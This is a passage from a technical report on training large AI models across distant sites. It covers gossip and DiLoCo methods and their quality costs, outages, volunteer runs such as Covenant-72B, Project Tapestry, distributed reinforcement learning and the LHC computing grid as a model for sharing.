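Another approach, the gossip method, needs no central synchroniser. Each worker exchanges weights with only a few others, and changes spread through the group over many rounds. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) pairs each worker with one or two random partners per round. The workers' copies of the model never match exactly, so the final model is their average.

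Gossip saves time when some sites are slow to send their weights and others are slow to train. Let C be the time a site needs to send its weights once, and S the time it spends on its training steps. A round of conventional exchange can last as long as the largest 2C plus the largest S, even if these come from different sites. With one gossip partner, a round lasts as long as the largest C + S at any single site.

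Suppose one site needs 10 minutes to send its weights and 10 to train, and another needs 2 minutes to send and 30 to train. A conventional round could take 50 minutes and a gossip round 32. A poorly connected site can also do fewer training steps per round so that the other sites do not have to wait for it.

Cagnasso and colleagues found their method competitive with DiLoCo at 30 steps between exchanges, and considerably faster when one worker had a slow link. A follow-up, *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), had each worker send only the weights that had changed most. With 16 workers, each can send values amounting to an eighth of the model per round, whereas each would send 1.875 times the model in a ring exchange. They trained a model of 134 million weights with 32 workers and got a lower loss than with any other gossip method they tried. This result does not show that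 gossip matches synchronous training.

A project with five large sites would gain less from gossip than a network of dozens would. In a ring of five, each site sends 1.6 times the model's size in data, compared with twice the model's size in full-size gossip with two partners. Gossip would reduce this traffic only if each site used one partner or sent only part of the weights.

### Splitting a model by expert

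Many current models use a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. This makes it natural to divide the training by expert. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each site trains its own experts and the shared parts that all tokens use, and leaves the other experts frozen. At each exchange, the sites average the shared parts and collect the newly trained experts from one another.

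One team trained a model of 2 billion weights on 16 machines connected by the internet, each with one accelerator. Each machine needed 35 gigabytes of memory, compared with 55 for DiLoCo, and the exchanges between machines carried a third less data. The model performed about as well as centrally trained models that had used similar amounts of computing. This is weaker evidence than training the same model both ways would give, because other teams trained the comparison models.

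A drawback of the method is that each expert learns only from the text its own site processes. Zhang and colleagues partly made up for this by blending similar experts early in training. Their machines still stored a complete copy of the model, so dividing the experts did not keep the weights from anyone.

### How much quality the methods cost

Charles and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on quality. They trained models of many sizes both synchronously and with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo than with synchronous training.

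| Weights in the model | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

A small difference in loss can represent a lot of computing. Charles and colleagues found that in synchronous training, loss falls roughly in proportion to N to the power −0.095, where N is the number of weights. Eight workers training the 2.4-billion-weight model had a loss 1.1 per cent higher than synchronous training. By that formula, a synchronous model with about 11 per cent fewer weights would do equally well. Because Charles and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, that smaller model would need about 20 per cent less computing, so the eight workers in effect wasted about a fifth of theirs. The same calculation gives about 6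 per cent for four workers at 10 billion weights.

The penalty shrinks as models grow, which is encouraging for a frontier project. But with four workers it did not shrink between 2.4 billion and 10 billion weights. This may be because Charles and colleagues predicted the training settings for their largest models from smaller ones instead of tuning them. A trillion-weight model would be a hundred times larger than the biggest they tested. Teams have since trained larger models across distant sites, but a controlled comparison requires paying for the same run twice.

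The penalty also grows with the time between exchanges. In the original tests by Douillard and colleagues, perplexity was 2.9 per cent higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50. Charles and colleagues found that long gaps harmed larger models less, and that DiLoCo could use larger batches than synchronous training without losing quality. A project could therefore use more accelerators at once and finish sooner, which would offset some of the penalty.

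Compression also has a limit. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, sending 4 bits per number raised the loss by only 0.09 per cent, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues, 2025) tests sending only the fastest-varying components of the momentum. With two workers and a very small language model, this method sent 14 times less data than DiLoCo for almost the same perplexity. With four workers, the saving fell to about eightfold and perplexity was 6 per cent higher, so the method may not extend well to more sites.

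Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, found a more worrying problem after pre-training. They trained a model of about 550 million weights with eight workers, then taught it to hold conversations and answer questions. It scored 25 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing, while the synchronous version scored 33 per cent. Switching to synchronous training after pre-training did not fix the problem. The researchers suspect that the workers' internal representations diverge between exchanges and no longer fit together when averaged.

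The Decoupled DiLoCo team did not find this when it gave its 5-billion-weight models the same further training. The decoupled model scored lower than the synchronous one on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4), much higher on mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) and about the same on programming. The team points out that the earlier study's model was already behind before the later stages of training began.

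The results of Charles and colleagues support that explanation. At the same model size and with eight workers, their DiLoCo runs finished only 0.045 behind in loss, while Acker and colleagues report a gap of 0.15 to 0.20. The two studies are not directly comparable because they used different data and different intervals between exchanges. Still, poorly chosen settings seem a more likely cause than an unavoidable flaw in the method. A project should test what its models can do after the later stages, because a problem like this one might not show up in pre-training loss alone.

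### Memory and unequal hardware

DiLoCo needs more memory than synchronous training, in which each site stores every weight along with two numbers that the training procedure uses to adjust it. DiLoCo also stores the momentum and the last shared version of the weight, which makes five numbers per weight instead of three, or two-thirds more. Douillard and colleagues reduced this in the streaming version by keeping most of the extra numbers in a server's ordinary memory and loading them one fragment at a time. For a model of 100 billion weights, they calculated that the accelerators would then need only 2 per cent more memory than in synchronous training.

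Every site also needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Storing three 4-byte numbers for each of a trillion weights takes 12 terabytes. A few hundred current accelerators can hold that, so memory should not exclude a national data centre from a run, though it could exclude a small university cluster.

Members will probably own different generations of chips, bought at different times. In a synchronous run, the faster sites would spend part of every step waiting for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo reports a test of this with eight workers on two types of Google chip, with some random variation in speed added. The slowest worker ran 18 per cent behind the fastest. The system spent 84 per cent of its time on useful work when it waited for all the workers. Without any waiting, it was never idle, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for late workers restored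 the score to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy.

Avraham and colleagues found that their own method tolerated much larger differences in machine speed. In tests on a model of about a billion weights, training still worked when some machines were ten times faster than others.

Some sites can join a training run for only part of its length. Decoupled DiLoCo describes a test with four permanent workers and up to twelve more added at intervals, to simulate borrowing machines that are free at night. With the most borrowed machines, the run took 62 per cent of the normal time, with no clear loss of quality. Synchronous training with the same borrowed machines took 80 per cent, partly because each newcomer had to receive the current model before the group could continue. Members could therefore lend a national supercomputer for part of a run without committing it for months.

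### Outages

Suppose each of five sites works 99 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated. All five then work at once only 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵). A synchronous run would stop for about 18 days a year, and for longer if it had to restart from a saved copy after each failure. If each site also depends on a cable that works 99 per cent of the time, all the sites and cables work at once only 90 per cent of the time. A method that carries on without the missing site would lose only that site's share of the computing, which averages 1 per cent over the year if no cables fail.

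Two experiments give some idea of how many missing updates a run can tolerate. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues gave every worker's update a 50 per cent chance of getting lost, and workers whose updates were lost continued from their own weights. Training was less stable, but final perplexity was only 2.1 per cent worse. Avraham and colleagues found less tolerance in their tests, where quality suffered once fewer than about 85 per cent of the machines took part in averaging. Quality recovered after they removed the failing machines from the group.

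In a project with five equal sites, a single outage leaves 80 per cent of the computing capacity. The two methods differ too much to give one threshold, but it seems wise to drop an absent site quickly and give it current weights before it rejoins. The decoupled system already leaves a missing worker out of the average, and a worker that has been away for a long time copies the current state from another.

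None of the experiments described here tested the loss of an entire national site for weeks. Decoupled DiLoCo simulated chip failures, which normally affect only part of a worker. If a whole site left, the remaining sites would process less text per step, so the run would take longer or need replacement machines. They would also lose access to any training data held only at that site.

The synchroniser can also fail. The team reduced that risk by dividing the synchroniser into as many parts as there were workers and running it on reliable ordinary processors. Together, the parts hold all the shared weights, so members would have to agree on where to put the parts.

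These methods can keep a training run going when updates are late or missing, but they do not prevent a site from sending falsified updates. Such updates could change every other site's copy of the model.

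## How large a model has been trained across sites

Two kinds of organisation have trained models across several sites, and their results are easy to confuse. Large companies have trained frontier models across their own data centres, linked by dedicated fibre. They publish little about this work, and in the clearest public case the buildings were close together. Smaller organisations pool separately owned machines over ordinary internet connections and publish nearly everything. Their runs have covered far greater distances, but with about a thousandth of the computing that a frontier model takes.

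### Companies that link their own campuses

The clearest public case is Google's Gemini 2.5. According to Epoch AI, the data centre buildings divided each batch of text between them, as in ordinary data parallelism. In May 2025, Nvidia tried the same approach over a much longer link, training a model of 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. That model is nearly five times as large as the biggest from the second group. But this was a test and may have been short. A short test can show that accelerators stay busy over a long link without showing that months of such training produce a good model.

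Microsoft has made the most ambitious announcement. In October 2025 it opened a data centre in Atlanta and connected it to another in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Both use a design called Fairwater, and each holds hundreds of thousands of Nvidia accelerators. TechInformed lists OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI teams among the network's users, and says Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year. That length does not show how much data the link between these two sites can carry.

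It is less clear how much the two sites do together. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job", which could mean a single pre-training run split between them. The company's more technical account, *Infinite scale* (2025), stresses assigning different kinds of work, such as pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production, to whichever site has room. This is easier because separate jobs need much less bandwidth than one divided run. These statements establish that the link exists and what Microsoft wants it for, but they are weaker evidence than a finished model with test scores would be.

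Distance alone should not prevent a training run from being split between sites. If two sites trained a trillion-weight model synchronously with 20-second steps, each would have to send about 0.8 terabits per second. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, one modern pair of fibres can carry about 51 terabits per second.

A company with a site this large may have little need to split a training run between sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the Atlanta site could sustain 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at 30 per cent of their peak speed. In 100 days that comes to 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about five times the compute used to train Grok 4.

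### Epoch AI's network of large sites

Epoch AI has described a much larger hypothetical run, divided across 23 sites. The network would draw 10 gigawatts from gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The sites would hold about 3.7 million accelerators and could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4, in about 100 days. The model would have 72 trillion weights.

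The sites would train synchronously, so neighbouring sites would need links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second in each direction. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, including $290 million to lay 4,800 kilometres of fibre, with the rest for switches. The total is less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. The sites would exchange data for about 0.22 seconds after each five-second step, so the run would take at most 5 per cent longer than on one campus.

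The 5 per cent figure depends on an extrapolation about batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each change to its weights. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond some size the extra text does little to improve the model. Epoch AI assumes that batches of 1.1 billion tokens would still work well, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained with batches of at most 63 million. If the largest useful batch were a quarter of Epoch AI's figure, each step would take about 1.2 seconds and the exchanges would add about 18 per cent to the training time.

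Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, found that moving data would limit training runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but that much larger batches might overcome this limit. The 23-site run exceeds this threshold, so it depends on larger batches working.

The amount of available power is also uncertain. Epoch AI acknowledges that these particular plants are unlikely to give up so much capacity, and uses them only to suggest how much might be available nearby. Its older estimate in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* put the power available to a distributed American network at 2 to 45 gigawatts.

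For a project that spans an ocean, the most important assumption in Epoch AI's design is that all the cable runs over land. A 6-petabit-per-second link would need 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Low-communication training would need far less. Traffic between neighbouring sites averages about 230 terabits per second when spread evenly over each five-second step. Exchanging updates once every 100 steps, with 4 bits per number instead of 16, would cut that to about 0.6 terabits per second, and MAREA could carry more than 300 times as much. However, the largest model trained in public with such methods has 72 billion weights, a thousandth of the number in Epoch AI's design.

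### Separate owners on ordinary connections

The organisations in the second group usually publish the number of weights and tokens in a run, which is enough to estimate the computation. The table's estimates assume that training takes about six FLOP per weight for every token, two on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. The last column gives scores on MMLU, where random guessing would get 25 per cent.

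| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Participants and hardware | Efficiency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (late 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved machines with 112 H100s in all | Computing 82% of the time | 32.7% |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | – | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 over the run, 17 at a time on average, with 8 or more B200s each | Computing 94.5% of the time | 67.1% |
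| Agora's Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly consumer hardware | 63% of a central cluster's | – |

INTELLECT-1, organised by the company Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo and exchanged updates every 100 steps, at 8 bits per number. Its machines trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took about 8 minutes. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained in the same period with a similar amount of computing. So training across distant sites does not seem to have made INTELLECT-1 much less capable, although it was weak by the standards of its day.

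Size alone is not enough to judge these runs. Consilience used almost five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 but did no better than guessing on MMLU. The two runs also used different training data and different methods of compressing updates, so the cause of the low score is hard to identify.

Before Agora, Pluralis had trained a model with 7.5 billion weights through a volunteer network, using its method of giving each machine one section of the model, according to Epoch AI. Anyone with suitable hardware could then join a run on Agora. Avraham and colleagues recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days, a combined rate of more than 30 a day. The system still processed about 170,000 tokens per second, and its loss stayed close to that of a centrally trained reference model.

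Agora's efficiency figure compares the text processed per unit of available computing with that of a central H100 cluster. The figures for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B measure only the share of time that machines spent computing instead of exchanging updates, so they leave out other kinds of waste.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed training run by separate owners as of December 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how anyone with the right hardware could join and earn rewards through a blockchain. Participants trained for 30 steps (20 minutes) at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. The published batch size and timings imply that the run took about 80 days.

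The exchanges were short because each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers, rounded to 2 bits. It then added whatever it had left out to its next update, which probably helps explain why 2-bit rounding worked here after it had badly damaged training in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments.

Even so, each update was about 2 gigabytes, and every participant had to download updates from up to 19 others. At the download limit of 500 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues give, this would take about ten minutes. The limit probably applied to each of a participant's eight accelerators, which would make the full connection about 4 gigabits per second. A university or business could buy a connection that fast, but few homes have one.

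The run also wasted computing that the 94.5 per cent figure leaves out. On average, 24.4 participants were submitting updates at any time, but the system used updates from only 16.9. The surplus let the system replace anyone who dropped out, and the system also rejected poor or suspicious work. A validator checked a sample of updates to see whether they reduced the model's error, and penalised participants whose updates helped more with random text than with the text assigned to them. This check deters people from claiming rewards for work they have not done. It would be less useful against a saboteur, who could submit an update that reduces the error and also plants a hidden flaw.

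Covenant-72B compares well with some older models trained in single data centres. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which dates from 2023, and 65.5 for K2, which has 65 billion weights. On a test of everyday reasoning it scored 80.6, slightly behind Llama 2 at 84.3 and K2 at 82.9. After further training for conversation, it solved 63.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with K2's 79.0. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the three models learned from different data, so the scores do not isolate the effect of training across sites.

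Fewer participants joined than expected, so the organisers had to extend the training schedule to reach their target number of tokens. They also relied on one company, Cloudflare, to store and deliver the updates, so an outage there could have delayed every participant.

### The gap to the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Developers rarely publish such figures for newer models. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a leading run in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

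The companies' multi-campus runs are harder to compare. Google has not published how much computation Gemini 2.5 took, but the model was among the leading ones of 2025, so the amount was probably much closer to Grok 4's than to Covenant-72B's. The computation in Nvidia's test cannot be estimated without the number of tokens. Google's main experiment with Decoupled DiLoCo took only about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The largest published run with low-communication methods therefore seems to have come from a small company and its volunteers.

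Epoch AI finds that the computation used in decentralised training runs over the internet has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. If that rate and the frontier's both continued from the end of 2025, decentralised runs would catch up with the frontier after about five and a half years. Among recent runs, however, Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 did about 15 months earlier, or roughly fivefold growth a year, which is no faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they do not suggest that the gap is closing.

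Epoch AI also doubts that these networks could gather enough hardware this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The machines that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site. From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, train models on 50 to 5,000 times more computation. It thinks the current growth could last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

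Epoch AI's figure of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the throughput of Covenant's network, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre, also looks wrong. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply about 8 × 10¹⁶, which is nearly 4,000 times less than the data centre. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's own estimate that the network would have to grow 30-fold to reach Folding@home's peak.

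### Project Tapestry

Of existing efforts, Project Tapestry looks most like a project between countries. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of research and open-source organisations, launched it in April 2026. The coalition reports 205 member organisations in 29 countries in *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs AMI Labs, joined as chief science adviser to guide the Alliance's work on Tapestry. He argues that most of the world can download open-weight models but has almost no part in shaping them.

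About 30 researchers and institutional partners met in Paris on 7 and 8 May 2026 to plan Project Tapestry. They included people from national AI programmes in India, Switzerland and Singapore, and from companies such as IBM and Nvidia, according to the AI Alliance's *A report from the first Project Tapestry planning workshop in Paris*. They outlined a design called "N+1", with one shared base model and any number of national or specialised versions.

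Each participant receives the base model and continues training it on its own data. It can then send back its weight changes, which the project reviews and combines into a new base model before the cycle repeats. Participants can also keep their own versions. A participant may share its data openly, let the consortium train on it without passing it on, keep it on its own machines and send only weight changes, or use it only for a private version.

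Christopher Nguyễn, of the company Aitomatic, called the guiding principle "anti-capture", meaning that no participant should lose the model because another changes its strategy. Dean Wampler of IBM proposed a versioned record of all contributions, with reviewers who could reverse any one of them. Reversing a contribution would be harder than in ordinary software, because every later update builds on weights that the contribution has already changed.

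In June, BharatGen, a publicly supported Indian programme that builds AI models for the country's languages, agreed to anchor India's part in the project. The other members at the first milestone were Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in New York, Aitomatic and Flower Labs.

The project completed that milestone, called Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. BharatGen, Monash and two further sites, in Sydney and Virginia, trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, while each site's training data stayed where it was. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* describes two proofs of concept and reports several results:

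- With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of times the sites merged their weights made the result about a third worse.
- The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner.
- When one site lost its connection, the other continued training on the latest update it had received.
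- Further training on culturally specific text changed a model's answers to surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

Milestone Zero showed that separate institutions in three countries, using different hardware, could run a common training system without pooling their data, but not that they could build a strong model together. The Alliance's summary doesn't give the model's size or the number of training tokens, so the scale of the work can't be compared with that of the runs above. If the Indian site took only a couple of updates from its partner, it did most of its training alone.

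Missed merges were also found to do much more harm than in laboratory tests. In the original DiLoCo tests, exchanging updates 20 times less often raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. Tapestry's sites may have merged so few times that losing half the merges mattered a great deal, or their data may have differed too much between sites. The two results may also use different measures of quality.

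One of the project's provisional work groups has the task of analysing what weight changes could reveal about the data behind them.

The goals of Milestone One, planned for September to November 2026, are to move from two nodes to many and to work out how often unequal sites should merge. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, are joining for this milestone. In October the Alliance announced wider collaboration with Vietnam and India. The roadmap calls for a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026. An attempt at frontier scale would come in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the project has found enough computing, data and money.

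### Which group a government project would resemble

A government project's hardware would resemble that of the companies, with a few large sites, permanent staff, and fibre that it could lease or lay itself. Five sites with 100,000 H100-class accelerators each, running at 30 per cent of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is around 2,700 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B, and about a quarter of the rough estimate for a leading run in December 2026. The thousandfold gap between internet training and Grok 4 comes mostly from how few accelerators the volunteers had, so it is a poor guide to what governments could do.

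Using few sites also limits the computing wasted by low-communication training. Epoch AI interprets the DiLoCo experiments as showing that eight sites need about 1.5 times as much computing as one for the same result, and extrapolates to six times as much for 10,000 sites. This is more pessimistic than the estimate that about a fifth of the computing is wasted for a 2.4-billion-weight model. On Epoch AI's curve, five sites would need about 1.4 times as much computing as one. That would add a significant cost to a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but it would not make the project impossible.

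The project's ownership would be closer to Tapestry's. Its members would have different chips, laws and budgets, and a site might fall behind because a national ministry had delayed an order. Unlike Tapestry, which has no single authority over its training runs, the project would have one leadership that could set common schedules and tell a fast site to wait or take on more data. It would also avoid the shortage of participants that slowed Covenant-72B if its members committed their machines in advance.

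No public run has combined frontier scale with long distances and separate national owners. A government project would probably be the first to try, and would be wise to train several smaller models across its sites before a full-sized run. If low-communication methods turned out to harm quality in a trillion-weight model, the project could switch to synchronous training over dedicated fibre without moving its accelerators, an option that volunteers on internet connections lack.

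## Dividing the work and sharing computing time

Most of the jobs a frontier developer runs either fit in one data centre or break into pieces that can run mostly independently. A government project can send these jobs to distant sites over connections that would be much too slow for pre-training.

### Which jobs need close links

The table sorts a frontier project's work by how closely its machines must be linked, starting with the most demanding job.

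| Work | What the machines exchange | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Large pre-training run | Changes to every weight, thousands of times or more | One very large site, or several using fast links or low-communication training |
| Learning from rollouts | Changes to the weights, within one cluster | One site |
| Producing rollouts | New weights coming in and finished attempts going out, every few minutes | Any site that can run the model |
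| Small experiments | Nothing between one experiment and the next | Any site big enough for a single experiment |
| Synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another) | One copy of the model in, text out | Any site that can run the model |
| Evaluation | One copy of the model in, test scores out | Any site that can run the model |
| Serving users | One copy of the model in, then requests and answers | Preferably near the users |

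Running a model takes far less memory than training it. With one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model needs 1 terabyte to run, compared with 12 to train, and one current server with eight accelerators can hold that 1 terabyte. A national cluster too small to train a frontier model could still produce rollouts or test data for one. However, it would need a copy of the weights, which adds another place they could be stolen from.

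### How developers divide their computing

The best public figures on how developers use their computing come from company accounts and press reports. These figures measure spending, which is only a rough guide to the amount of calculation because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D computing budget, 12.3 per cent of the Chinese developer Z.ai's and, with video models included, 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

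Serving users also takes a large share of computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D computing and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, and roughly equal amounts on the two in 2025. According to its breakdown of company spending, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

If a project used half its computing to serve users, and final runs took 10 to 23 per cent of the other half, those runs would need only 5 to 11 per cent of the total. About nine-tenths could then go to work that doesn't require linking distant sites.

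That is probably too optimistic for a government project. The largest experiments are training runs that need thousands of accelerators in one place, and a project with few users would use a bigger share of its computing time for final runs. But the final-run figures also include reinforcement learning, and much of that can run at other sites.

Despite these shares, a project needs a big site, because it has to complete its pre-training run somewhere and a hundred small clusters running experiments can't do that.

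### Learning from rollouts made elsewhere

Reinforcement learning is the part of training that spreads most easily. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe the first globally distributed run of this kind on a model of 32 billion weights. Their company, Prime Intellect, kept the learning on its own training cluster and let volunteers around the world produce the rollouts. One cycle worked like this:

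1. The training cluster published its current weights, and relay servers passed them to the volunteers' machines. The file was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes to arrive on average.
2. Each machine took an assigned set of mathematics or programming problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times.
3. A program gave each attempt 1 point if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, with a small deduction for missing a requested length. In the run with shorter answers, the first results came back about 10 minutes after the weights had arrived.
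4. Checking servers spent about a minute confirming, from a sample, that the volunteers had used the right model.
5. Once it had 4,096 usable attempts, the training cluster changed the weights eight times, using 512 attempts for each change. This took about 22 minutes.

The cluster trains the model by comparing attempts at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so a right answer scores 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts get the same score, the comparison gives no training signal, so the system discards them and requests more. Harder problems therefore need more attempts for each useful one.

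The remote machines kept working with older weights instead of waiting for the cluster to finish, so the cluster always learned from attempts by a model at least two cycles out of date. In earlier tests on a model of 1.5 billion weights, delays of up to four cycles did not slow learning. Because of this tolerance, a 14-minute transfer delayed training very little.

In INTELLECT-2, generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computing as learning from them, or 82 per cent of the total. The model improved only slightly on a mathematics competition, from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The starting model had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The project is good evidence that the arrangement works, but it is not good evidence of how much a frontier model could gain from it.

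Sending the whole model every time would not work at frontier size. A trillion weights at 2 bytes each come to 2 terabytes, which would take seven and a half hours to send at INTELLECT-2's average speed.

Engineers have since found that they rarely need to send most of a model's weights. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that one step of reinforcement learning changed between 1 and 3 per cent of the weights in most of the models tested. So few change because reinforcement learning makes much smaller adjustments than pre-training, and the machines that produce rollouts store each weight in only 16 bits, so the smallest adjustments disappear in rounding. The training cluster can therefore send only the changed weights and their positions, and the remote copy will still be exact.

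For a model of 8 billion weights, this made each transfer 79 times smaller. Sending the full 16 gigabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second link had taken 128 seconds, longer than the 45 seconds needed for the rollouts. With the smaller transfers, training across up to four regions in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific came within 9 per cent of the speed of an ideal single data centre. The largest model tested in *AuroraRL* had 14 billion weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also reports transfers more than 100 times smaller, in a live run over the public internet with a model of 7 billion weights.

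The strongest evidence comes from the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how Cursor, the maker of a commercial programming tool, trained a model of 1.04 trillion weights. Clusters in the United States and Europe produced the rollouts. After every step, the training cluster uploaded the changes in the weights to ordinary cloud storage, and each remote cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the model. The changes came to "a handful of gigabytes", several hundred times less than the full model. The remote clusters needed no direct connection to the training cluster, and training continued through partial and full outages of the services that produced rollouts.

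Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent on Cursor's own programming test, compared with 36.0 for the open model it started from and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some of the gain over the open model came from extra pre-training before reinforcement learning. Still, a company has used this method to build a competitive model of frontier-like size, while nobody has publicly pre-trained a comparable model across an ocean.

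Cursor trained its model on real programming tasks, and each attempt needed its own virtual computer. Cursor ran hundreds of thousands of these on ordinary processors in four regions, so a project member with no accelerators could still contribute by running them.

Cursor also had to correct for tiny rounding differences between its training and rollout systems. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so these differences could send the same token to different experts. The training cluster would then learn from calculations that the remote machine had never made. Cursor had the remote machines report which experts they used, and the training cluster generally used the same ones. Members with different brands of chip would need a similar fix.

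Sending only one copy of the weights to each site also helps. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a test with rollouts in a second data centre, in which every accelerator waited 7.8 seconds when each group fetched its own copy. When one group fetched the weights and the others copied them locally, the first group waited 2.5 seconds and the rest 0.45. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that produces rollouts on accelerators that are also serving users, using whatever capacity the users leave free. A project could use this to generate training data on each member's accelerators when demand from users is low.

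### The LHC grid

Physicists have shared computing between countries for more than two decades. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid links about 170 computing centres in some 40 countries to process data from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest particle accelerator. The grid runs around two million jobs a day, and CERN supplies only about a fifth of its computing capacity.

The centres fall into tiers. CERN is Tier 0, which stores the original data and does the first round of processing. More than a dozen large national centres form Tier 1. Together they hold a second copy of the data and reprocess it as the software improves. Tier 2 consists mostly of universities, which run simulations and physicists' own analyses.

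Members commit their resources through pledges. Each year, the experiments estimate how much processing and storage they will need, and an independent group of experts reviews the request. Funding agencies then pledge capacity for the coming year, and a board of their representatives meets twice a year to compare pledges with needs. The memorandum behind the system isn't legally binding. It relies on countries not wanting to miss their pledges and let down their own physicists in front of every other funding agency.

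Because sites own very different processors, the grid measures computing time in hours weighted by a benchmark score. Since 2023 the benchmark has consisted of seven programs taken from physics experiments, and an hour on a processor that runs them twice as fast counts twice as much. Each site's records go to a central accounting system, where anyone in the collaboration can compare use with pledges. The memorandum also sets reliability targets, from 95 per cent availability at Tier 2 to 99 per cent for the most urgent services at Tier 1.

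The large experiments have regularly received more processor time than members had pledged, because centres let them use machines that would otherwise be idle.

The grid's work was easier to divide than a frontier project's would be. Every particle collision is a separate event, so a computer in Taipei can analyse one batch while a computer in Lyon analyses another. If a job fails, the system runs it again somewhere else. A site that works at half speed delivers half as many results without slowing the others, whereas in a synchronous training run every other site would have to wait for it.

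Rollouts are much closer to grid jobs, but they soon go out of date as the model changes, while a collision analysis is still useful if it arrives a month late. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the last five versions of the weights. A frontier project could borrow the grid's pledges and accounting for rollouts, but it would also have to measure how quickly each site returned its work.

### Who gets which machines

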